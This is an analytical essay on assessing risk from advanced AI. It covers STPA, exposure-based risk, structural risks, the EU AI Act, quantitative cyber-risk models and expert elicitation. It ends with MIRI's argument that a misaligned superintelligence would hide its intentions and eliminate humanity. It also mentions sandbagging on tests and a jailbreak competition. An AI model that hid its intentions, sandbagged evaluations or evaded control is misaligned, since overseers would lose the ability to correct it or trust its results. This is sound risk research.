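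STPA, a method that starts from losses and examines who controls what, already treats a hazard as a state of the whole system. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted it to AI and tried it on three projects. One was a Dutch program that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The second, in Canada, learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give each diabetic patient. The third was a type of tool that turns written descriptions into pictures, which some artists use to plan videos.

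They kept STPA's four steps but changed what goes into them. They counted harm to privacy, creativity and a doctor's reputation as losses, as well as injury and death. Each analysis covered the work of collecting data, building the model and using it, because the developers controlled these activities but had little control over what the model learned. They also let a component change roles. For example, a sepsis alert is advice if the doctor may ignore it, but it effectively controls her if the hospital requires her to act on it.

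For the sepsis program, one hazard was that a doctor misdiagnoses the baby, for example because she misunderstands an alert. Rismani and colleagues point out that an audit of the program's accuracy or fairness could find nothing wrong, because the harm comes from both an imperfect alert and a doctor who misreads it or trusts it too much. In several projects, information also didn't get back to earlier teams. For example, people building a picture generator often used data that another group had collected, and had no way to tell that group about problems.

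They also found scenarios that ordinary STPA doesn't usually consider, in which the system changes after the analysis. A developer may retrain the model, or people may start using it for something new, while the safeguards stay the same. In the hospital, this would happen if the managers began using the doctors' summaries to decide which patients to send home.

The three projects show that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods would, because Rismani and colleagues didn't try another method on the same systems. The lead author did the analyses, and for the sepsis program she relied mainly on one published paper and a preliminary meeting with its developers. An analyst can also leave out social factors, and a method built on control and feedback doesn't describe people working together as equals very well. None of the three systems was an agent.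 Rismani and colleagues think a map of who controls what would also help with agents, and it might, but an analyst who doesn't know what an agent can do will struggle to draw that map.

### Small hazards and very wide exposure

Zanotti and colleagues analyse AI risk using the same three factors used for floods and volcanoes: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They argue that most discussion of AI concentrates on hazard. A program that looks for skin cancer poses a serious hazard because a missed tumour can kill. A robot that keeps old people company is unlikely to injure anyone and meets few people, but those people may be easy to deceive or upset, so the main concern is their vulnerability.

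Their most useful example is the recommender system, which chooses the videos, posts or advertisements that people see online. It does little harm to most users, but it may reach almost everyone on a popular platform. Suppose the hospital's model seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of the 5,000 patients with allergies each year, which is 5 people. A recommender system that seriously harms 1 in a million of its 500 million users harms 500. An assessor who compared the two systems by the danger to one user would investigate the hospital's model first, even though the recommender system harms a hundred times as many people.

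People can also use the three factors to act on dangers they haven't identified. Zanotti and colleagues accept that nobody can reduce an unspecified hazard, but a regulator can keep a new model out of critical work, limit how many people use it at first, and protect vulnerable groups. Exposure can grow very quickly unless someone deliberately limits it. OpenAI's language model ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its public release in November 2022.

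They also recognize that starting small can miss dangers that appear only when a great many people use a system. Doctors on one ward that tries the summaries still know how to work from the full record, but if every hospital in the country uses the same model for ten years, the same omission could occur everywhere at once, and fewer doctors would be used to working without the model. A trial on one ward would be good evidence about the omissions but very poor evidence about the effects of such wide, prolonged use.

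Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same factors to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They assign a kind of research to each. Making systems withstand attacks and unusual situations reduces vulnerability, monitoring them reduces exposure, and alignment, which aims to make a model's goals and behaviour match what people want, reduces the hazard. They then add a fourth term:

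risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that "×" only means that the factors interact, so the formula isn't meant for calculating risk. The fourth term, ability to cope, is there because people can recover from most accidents. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk of a permanent catastrophe is "limitlessly great".

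An assessor who accepts this can't say that one AI system is safer than another, and the same is true of an assessor who treats extinction as infinitely bad. Exposure is also hard to interpret when everyone on Earth is within reach. It makes more sense as the time operators spend running a dangerous system, which an alarm could shorten.

Hendrycks and Mazeika do offer a better way to compare systems, by counting the nines in the probability that nothing goes wrong. A 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe for a year has two nines, and 99.9% has three. If the yearly chance stays the same, catastrophe takes about 100 years on average with two nines and about 1,000 with three, so every extra nine is worth having. This comparison requires only the probability of a catastrophe, not an estimate of how bad it would be.

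### When there is no single event

In all these cases, somebody can point to when things started to go wrong. That isn't possible for the "structural risks" that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes. These risks come from many people and systems interacting, with no single one at fault. The paper calls them a much bigger category in which each risk often needs its own approach, and it concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

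Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe introduced the idea in a 2019 article. They thought that people who worry only about misuse and accidents would overlook "how technology shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful". For instance, AI might help a country find its rival's hidden nuclear missiles. The rival could no longer count on striking back after an attack, so in a crisis it would have a reason to launch first. War would become more likely even though the AI worked properly and nobody misused it.

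The hospitals could also face a structural risk. Each one saves money by giving doctors less time to read records, and any hospital that refuses loses patients to cheaper ones. After ten years, hardly anyone reads a full record. No manager has been reckless by the standards of the others, and the problem can't be traced to a particular day.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks the usual division into accidents and misuse encourages people to ignore such pressures. In the discussion of *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), he writes that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and that people who hear of accidents may think developers only need to be more careful, when competition is pushing them to be less careful. Rohin Shah replies that "structural" sounds even more like an excuse, since it suggests that nobody was in the wrong, whereas people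 call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Both have a point, and they disagree less than it seems if structure describes a cause and not a separate kind of risk. For example, competition between hospitals can help cause an ordinary accident with penicillin.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh extends this way of thinking to existential risk. She distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by an AI far more capable than people, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Toby Ord, by contrast, deliberately uses "catastrophe" for a "single decisive event" and not for a combination of events that are bad when taken together.

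Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might manage any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to manage. The scenario comes with no probability, so it can show how a collapse might happen but not how likely one is.

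### Can a definition based on events include these cases?

There is a good case that a risk assessment can cover harm that builds up gradually. Even Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe ends with a triggering event. Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios can also include gradual harm, because a scenario can take ten years. For example, one entry could be "Hospitals cut reading time, doctors lose the habit of checking, and then a faulty update removes allergies from every summary in the country." Health assessors already estimate harm that has no dramatic event, such as kidney disease from solvent vapour.

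If a decline has no trigger, an assessor can define an event by choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe "enfeeblement", in which people hand over so many important tasks to machines that they forget how to do them and can no longer govern themselves. Nobody could name the day this happened, but an assessor could ask how likely it is that by 2040 fewer than half of newly qualified doctors will be able to diagnose a patient from the full record alone. She would have to defend her choice of one half, but could collect evidence on the question every year.

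The case against focusing on the event is that it may be the least informative part of the analysis. Suppose a serious shock, such as a long power cut or a bank failure, hits a country once every five years on average. While the country's institutions are healthy, 1 shock in a million leads to collapse, so the yearly risk is 1 in 5 million. Years of disruption then weaken the institutions until 1 shock in 1,000 leads to collapse, and the yearly risk rises to 1 in 5,000. The risk is a thousand times higher although shocks are no more common. An engineer who put "power cut" at the centre of a bow-tie diagram would add barriers against power cuts, but the weakened country could still collapse after a bank failure.

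Adding up separate assessments could also go wrong. Five assessors might each study one disruption, assume the rest of society was coping well, and correctly report that their own was tolerable. None of them would have estimated the combined risk from all five. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) makes a similar point about structural risks, which may depend on one another and on many shared causes.

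The two sides are mostly arguing about different things, one about the definition of risk and the other about methods. A definition that refers to events can include structural and accumulative cases, as long as an event may be a long scenario or the crossing of a threshold. Methods that look for one hazardous event and put barriers on either side of it suit these cases badly. In the example of the weakened country, AI would be raising vulnerability, and the hazard would be the power cut. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) kept Guide 51's definition of risk, but had a useful term, "cross-cutting risk factor", for anything that contributes to several risks at once, such as this vulnerability. An assessor can track such a factor without predicting which shock will come next, for example by checking each year how many doctors still open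 the full record.

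## How well do general risk frameworks fit advanced AI?

A hospital that checks each year how many doctors still open the full record is doing ordinary risk management. The company that built the hospital's language model has a harder job, because it knows little about who will use the model or for what. It can choose from several general risk frameworks, but most of the people who wrote standards for AI were thinking of narrower systems.

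### What the frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act (2024), which is legally binding, defines risk in Article 3 much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Article 9 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. Providers must also estimate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

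The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Roughly, this is a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because the models harm health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to do so, and covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

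Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it helps developers meet are binding and have applied since August 2025. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a 2026 article in The National Law Review.

Two other frameworks are voluntary. The American standards institute, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI, so it starts from an organisation's objectives.

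Several AI companies have also written their own frameworks, which mostly rely on capability thresholds. If a model can do something dangerous, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards. Companies that sign the Code must keep a framework, but they have a lot of freedom to choose the thresholds and can revise them. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

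### Deciding what the assessment covers

Suppose the developer of the hospital's model is assessing a new version before release. Under nearly all these frameworks, the developer should begin by stating what the system is for, who will use it and how they might misuse it. The hospital could do this in an afternoon, but the developer's list would have to include summarising records, writing software, tutoring children and thousands of uses that no customer has thought of yet.

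In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the difficulties at each stage of an assessment. They found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. NIST suggests profiles for particular sectors, such as healthcare. A healthcare profile would help a hospital, but an AI developer would need a profile for every sector its customers work in.

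It is also unclear where the system ends. A software firm may retrain the developer's model on medical text and sell it to the hospital, which connects it to its own database. If the retraining makes the model ignore old nursing notes, the developer's tests won't show it. The firm may assume the developer has checked for such problems, and the hospital may assume the firm has. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list these dependencies or say who is responsible for them.

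Risk can sometimes be assessed without knowing a product's final use. A company that makes steel bolts doesn't know what people will build with them, but it can state the load each bolt will hold, and builders can use that figure to assess their own designs. An AI model's developer can't give such a simple specification, because what the model does depends on the wording of the request, the tools it can use and the software around it.

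### Finding the hazards

The usual methods for finding hazards suit a system with clear limits and an intended function for each part. In a HAZOP, for instance, "the pipe carries something other than solvent" is a useful prompt, but the equivalent for an AI model, "the model writes something other than a good answer", covers almost everything that could go wrong, so it doesn't help the team identify specific hazards.

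Assessors can start from published lists of AI risks instead, or from databases of past incidents. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from an earlier review that a long list can look complete when it isn't. They also point out that people report incidents to these databases voluntarily, so incidents that attract attention are more likely to be recorded. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably get an entry, while a model that leaves 50 allergies out of its summaries each year may not.

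Companies' own frameworks have a different gap, because they focus more on what a model can do and tends to do than on how people will deploy it. The same model is more dangerous if it can send emails and run programs than if it can only answer questions. Developers following the Code of Practice do have to consider such differences in deployment.

The AI Act limits the search for risks to those that are known or reasonably foreseeable. This is fair to providers, since they can't list a danger that nobody could have foreseen. But a provider could comply fully and still miss a danger like the one the divers of the 1970s faced, so compliance is only weak evidence that the list of risks is complete.

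### Working out how likely the harm is

An engineer assessing a pump can look up how often similar pumps have failed. The developer of a new AI model mostly has capability tests, which show what the model can do under test conditions. To estimate the probability of harm from those results, the developer also needs evidence about who would use the capability, how often, and what would stop them.

The tests can also understate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues mention that testers may allow it fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than later users will have. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the result, and some companies check for "sandbagging",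 in which a model deliberately does badly.

Experts have more past experience to draw on for some dangers than for others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, where experts can consult decades of incident records, with biological attacks, where they have to reason mainly about attacks that haven't happened. The absence of recent biological attacks does put an upper limit on how common they have been. But that limit comes from years when attackers had little or no help from AI, so, like a record of pouring solvent safely only in winter, it may not hold when conditions change.

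### Judging whether the risk is acceptable

Other industries often state acceptable risk as a probability. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between limits like these, safety engineers commonly expect operators to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

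A capability threshold is not a limit of this kind, because risk also depends on how many people use the model. Suppose 1 user in 10 million would try to make a biological weapon with a model's help, and 1 in 100 of those would succeed. With 100,000 users, the expected number of successes is 0.0001. With 500 million users of the same model, it is 0.5, which is 5,000 times higher. The big advantage of thresholds is that a developer can test for a capability before anyone is hurt. Crossing one is a sensible reason to investigate further, but it can't show how much risk remains once safeguards are in place.

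Many developers also judge a model by its "marginal risk", meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as the world without the model, the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can grow unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, a company might accept ten in a row, but the tenth will be about 2.6 times as risky as the original model.

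People don't agree on a scale of severity either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. If current trends continue, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 kinds. With practical safeguards, they still put it above 10% for five, including weapons and cyberattacks as well as inequality and unemployment. The study's examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Most people would consider a million deaths far worse, so two experts who both answered "10%" may have had different disasters in mind.

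These answers are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all had the same underlying cause, it could be as low as 10%. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks usually judge each risk separately and often don't explain how to combine them. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to put on the same scale as deaths.

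### Reducing the risk

Inherently safe design avoids a hazard altogether, for example by using a solvent that doesn't burn. The closest equivalent in AI is to remove dangerous information from the training data so that the model never learns it. Some evidence suggests this can keep a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but it works less well against simpler tendencies, such as using abusive language. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model, but skilled users can often recover it with clever requests or further training.

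That leaves guards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways to get past the safeguards of models from seven companies. The Code of Practice requires a safety margin to allow for safeguards that fail and for tests that understate a model's abilities. For example, a developer could add protection once a model passes half the tests it would need to pass to cross a threshold. Companies' own frameworks often have no such margin.

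Reassessing a system after reducing a risk works only if the system stays the same for long enough. A developer may leave a released model unchanged, but customers can give it new tools or retrain it, and the developer will soon replace it. If an assessment takes three months and a new version comes out every two, the assessment will always describe an old model. Developers also often use their most advanced models inside the company first, so some people may be exposed to their risks before the assessment for public release begins.

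### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues explain that engineers can't assess a modern AI model as they would a power station, because nobody can divide the model into parts with separate failure rates. The model may also meet its objective in a way its designers didn't expect.

They keep the general approach but start the search for hazards from "aspects" of the system instead of components. These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and its "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. The assessor also considers which areas of society the system could affect. The hospital's model can write persuasively, has knowledge of medicines and might be able to send messages to patients. None of these looks alarming alone, but together they suggest that the model could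 persuade patients to stop taking their medicine, a hazard that an assessor might otherwise miss.

The assessor then describes the path to harm from both ends. She works forwards, as in an event tree, by asking what could follow if the model sent a wrong message. She also works backwards, as in a fault tree, by starting with a patient who has stopped taking insulin and asking what could have led to that. She then considers whether the harm could grow because it builds up over many messages, somebody exploits the system, or hundreds of hospitals use the same model.

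Finally, she estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, using broad bands because precise figures would be misleading. For misuse, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest the formula

P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(somebody misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm, if somebody misuses it)

If she puts these at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 for the coming year, the product is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. With bands that each cover a factor of ten, she would record "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". But if each of her three figures could be three times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 54,000 to 1 in 74. That range touches four bands, so she can overstate her precision even by recording a single broad band.

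For this reason, the written record is probably more valuable than the band. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to document their evidence and assumptions alongside each estimate, which lets a second assessor who disagrees see whether the dispute is about the model or the people who might misuse it. The list of aspects should also keep her from testing only the best-known dangers. She may still miss some, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample margin for unforeseen dangers.

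### Joining scenarios to numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a method that produces a figure for the expected damage. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in their example, and keep a small number that represent the rest.
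2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. Choose something measurable about the AI model, usually its results on a standard set of test tasks, called a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
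6. Combine the estimates.

Suppose 50 gangs each attack 20 small firms a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is 50 × 20 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $4 million a year. The experts expect AI to raise these figures to 60 gangs, 30 attacks each, a 3% success rate and $250,000 per success, which comes to $13.5 million a year. No factor rises by more than half, but the damage more than triples. The higher success rate alone would raise the damage only to $6 million, so someone who looked only at that rate would miss most of the increase.

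The experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this thousands of times produces a spread of possible totals. Each run uses a single expert's figures because the estimates may depend on each other. For example, an expert who expects many more attacks may also expect more of them to succeed.

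Murray and colleagues state their assumptions openly, some of which matter a lot. Analysts normally include a "leak" term for routes to harm that they haven't modelled, much like the catch-all line in Kaplan and Garrick's table, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Their choice of scenarios favours kinds of attack that have been common in the past. Their model also assumes that a higher success rate doesn't attract more gangs, though they accept that it might. They warn that the model probably understates the risk if a few attacks could do enormous damage, and they don't claim that it works for gradual harms such as disruption of the job market.

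A strength of quantified models is that people can see when they are wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage by ten and yearly losses hardly change, somebody will have to explain the discrepancy. A prediction that AI will increase the damage "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

### What experts made of the same test results

The fifth step depends on experts, and Murray, Papadatos and colleagues had already piloted it in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 problems from hacking competitions that records the fastest human team's time on each. They invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop, and 11 accepted, though some dropped out.

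The experts considered a criminal group that has already got into a large company's systems through a fraudulent email. Professional forecasters gave the criminals a 25% chance of creating and installing malicious software without a language model. For each of five Cybench problems, taken in order of difficulty, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest problem their language model could solve. The experts worked in two groups, and each expert gave an estimate, discussed it with their group and then gave a second one.

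The published second estimates come from seven people for the first two problems and five for the rest.

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest problem the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues estimated that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. That estimate is out of date, but the disagreement about the hardest problem is still instructive. Group A thought the attackers' chance would nearly triple, because many criminal gangs have limited technical skills and a model this good would make up for that. Group B thought it would rise by about half, because real attacks involve many connected difficulties that a self-contained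 puzzle leaves out. The five answers average 58%, which is not close to what anyone in either group believed.

The two groups met separately, and the gap between their averages on the fourth problem grew from about 18 percentage points before the discussions to 25 afterwards. Within each group, people moved towards a shared view, so the five answers may amount to little more than two independent opinions. With so few people, it is also impossible to tell how much of the gap came from who happened to be in which group.

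Some of the spread came from ambiguity in the question. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the problem every time or only once. The teams that assessed the ammonia store had similar trouble with an undefined pipe break. But a better definition wouldn't settle whether competition problems are good evidence about real attacks. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend more direct tests, such as "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

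### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) later applied all six steps to nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part and worked on only one scenario, in which criminals lock the computers of small and medium-sized firms and demand a ransom. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, and the exercise had two rounds spread over weeks or months.

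The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the difference may be because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no such limit.

Some experts were also poor judges of their own uncertainty, or at least didn't treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. If they had, they should have given wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another, and 0.38 on average. One participant's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the participant had ignored the baseline.

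For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five different experts. They first tested it on the ransom scenario, where its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Even with such close agreement on the probabilities, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's once all the factors were multiplied together.

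The results suggested that the AI of late 2025 made attacks more damaging overall in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced the expected damage in the other two. The simulated experts thought AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by removing some of the rare, very large losses. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, as they are very uncertain. They published them so that other experts could identify which estimates they disagree with.

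### Apply the frameworks, adapt them or put probability second?

The hospital could apply the existing frameworks largely unchanged. It has a definite purpose for the model, records to test it on and a clear idea of harm, and within a few months it will have real omissions to count. Someone who wants developers to use these frameworks too can point out that many of the present failings have little to do with the frameworks themselves. Ziosi and colleagues attribute several to poor implementation, such as letting developers choose and pay their outside assessors. It would be premature to call a method unsuitable because companies have applied it badly.

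This position would gain support if assessments made before release regularly predicted what happened afterwards. For example, with each new version of the model, the rate of missed allergies on real wards might stay close to the rate in the tests. But success on the wards wouldn't show that the same methods work for a developer with millions of unknown users.

Those who want to adapt the frameworks accept that a general-purpose model lacks a fixed purpose and known failure rates, but think assessors can do without them. They look for hazards by aspect, build scenarios and consult experts where records are lacking. The ransom scenario suits this approach well because there are many past attacks to compare it with. The case for adaptation would be stronger if the risk models' predictions came true, or if separate teams reached similar figures after agreeing on a scenario, as the ammonia teams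 did for one of the pipe breaks. Uplift studies that brought groups like A and B closer together would also support it.

A third view is that some dangers, such as losing control of a future AI system, are too uncertain for decisions to rest mainly on probabilities. There is no past rate to start from, and experts may disagree about what would count as evidence. People with this view can still use robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It involves testing each option against many possible futures and looking for one that does tolerably well in most of them, rather than the one that does best under a single forecast.

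Suppose a developer has three options for releasing a medical model. The invented figures show the net benefit in millions of dollars.

| | Release it to every hospital | Start with 20 hospitals | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works as expected | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| It has a serious flaw that shows up in use | −500 | −10 | 0 |

Starting with 20 hospitals isn't the best option in either row, but it is close to the best in both. It has the highest expected benefit of the three options whenever the chance of a flaw is between about 6% and 87%, so a developer who can't tell whether the chance is 10% or 60% still knows to choose it.

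With only two futures, this method amounts to a probability calculation with a wide range. In practice, though, the developer compares the options first and then only has to judge whether the chance is likely to fall outside the range, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. The method can still miss scenarios. If the flaw appeared only after every hospital had used the model for years, the trial at 20 hospitals wouldn't catch it, and the middle column would need a much worse figure. Deciding which futures are plausible enough to include also takes a rough judgement of probability. Ziosi and colleagues describe the suitability of such methods for advanced AI as largely untested.

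The case for putting probability second would be stronger if experts' estimates stayed far apart after they had agreed on the scenario and seen the same evidence, or if new incidents kept falling outside the listed kinds. An assessor could use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, though only if people report incidents fairly consistently. If that estimated chance fell steadily as reports accumulated, assessors would have more reason to trust estimates based on the list.

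The three positions suit different dangers from the same AI system. A developer might count missed allergies, model the risk of ransom attacks, and refuse to rely on any figure for loss of control. But it has to make one decision about release, and it can't work out from good figures for the first two dangers how much weight to give the third.

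## Has the problem posed by advanced AI been identified?

A developer that won't rely on any numerical estimate of the risk of losing control of AI still has to decide how seriously to take that risk. The worry is that an AI system could become so capable that people could no longer correct it or switch it off, and that a catastrophe would follow. Some researchers think this problem is clear enough to justify a worldwide ban on building such systems, while others think nobody has shown that it exists. They disagree partly about what counts as identifying a problem, which can mean naming the consequence, naming the hazard, describing how the hazard would lead to the consequence, or confirming that the hazard is real.

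### Naming the consequence and the hazard

The consequence is the easiest part of the problem to identify. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many leading AI researchers signed it. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) lists the main objections, none of which is about the consequence itself. Critics said that the risk was speculative, that talking about it distracted people from harm AI was already doing, and that companies were using it to avoid regulation.

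"Loss of control" is vaguer than "extinction", since it also covers futures in which people survive but no longer make the important decisions. An assessor should specify which she means, because a probability estimate for one doesn't apply to the other.

Sætra and Danaher suggest that both camps use an ordinary risk matrix. "Runaway AI" might be rated low in likelihood and very high in impact, while discrimination by AI systems would have a lower impact but be almost certain. This is a sensible way to stop people treating the two risks as rivals, and a company can put a risk on the matrix and still decide to tolerate it for now. But a rating of "low" needs evidence as much as a number would, and they offer their ratings only as illustrations.

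*The Problem* (2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has worked on the technical side of the problem for two decades. It describes the hazard as an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, with goals its developers didn't intend. Nobody has built one. Engineers can carry out a HAZOP on a plant before it is built, but they work from drawings, and nobody has drawings of a superintelligence.

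Other writers describe the hazard differently. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion linked loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar mental states. MIRI's argument requires only that the system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, as a chess program does when it plays to win. Testing for consciousness would be quite different from testing for that kind of persistence, so writers who have identified a hazard have not all identified the same one.

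### MIRI's path to extinction

MIRI's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Companies will build a superintelligence unless governments stop them.
2. It will pursue its goals persistently, because long and difficult tasks require persistence and customers will pay for it.
3. Its goals will be the wrong ones.
4. With almost any wrong goal, it will have reasons to get rid of people, who use resources it could use and might build a rival to it.
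5. It will succeed, because it will think much faster than people and develop better technology.

The third step is the least obvious. Developers adjust a model until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it. MIRI thinks this will usually produce a goal that merely coincided with good behaviour in training. It compares training with evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste led people to nutritious food until they invented junk food.

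MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. They think it is impossible today to predict what a superintelligence would want or how it would act, but they argue that nobody needs to know this to predict the outcome. A person playing against Stockfish, the strongest chess program, can't predict its moves but can safely predict that she will lose.

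### When can somebody predict the outcome without the path?

People often make good predictions of this kind. If somebody throws a lit match into a room full of solvent vapour, an engineer can't tell which drum will burst first, but she knows that the room will burn. She can ignore the details because they all lead to the same result. In general,

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(path i) × P(catastrophe, if path i), summed over the possible paths

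An assessor who doesn't know how a superintelligence would develop can estimate the risk reliably only if nearly every path has a similar probability of catastrophe. Suppose there are three possible paths. If each would lead to catastrophe with a probability of at least 0.9, the overall probability is at least 0.9, however she divides her confidence among them. But if the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1, the overall probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95. If she considers the paths equally likely, it is 0.65.

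MIRI argues that we can expect a bad outcome from advanced AI without knowing which goals it will have, because most possible goals would be very bad for people. It compares humanity to someone holding a lottery ticket, who shouldn't conclude that she has a 50% chance of winning just because she doesn't know which numbers will come up, since most tickets lose. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that not knowing the details makes a good outcome as likely as a bad one.

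It is a weaker argument for 90%. Counting the possible goals gives the odds only if developers are about as likely to end up with one goal as another. Builders usually produce houses, even though most ways of piling up bricks don't make one. MIRI would reply that developers aren't like builders, because they don't understand what training produces. That may be right, but it means that anyone who accepts the 90% has to accept a particular account of how training shapes goals, even if she has no idea what the goals will be.

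The chess comparison has a similar gap, because Stockfish and its opponent start with the same pieces. A much stronger player can still lose if she starts without her queen, and people would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the armies. MIRI replies that a superintelligence thinking 10,000 times as fast as a person would do about 200 years of thinking every week, and that it would hide its intentions until it could win. MIRI accepts that experiments take time and would slow the system down, but how much they would slow it down is also a fact about the path.

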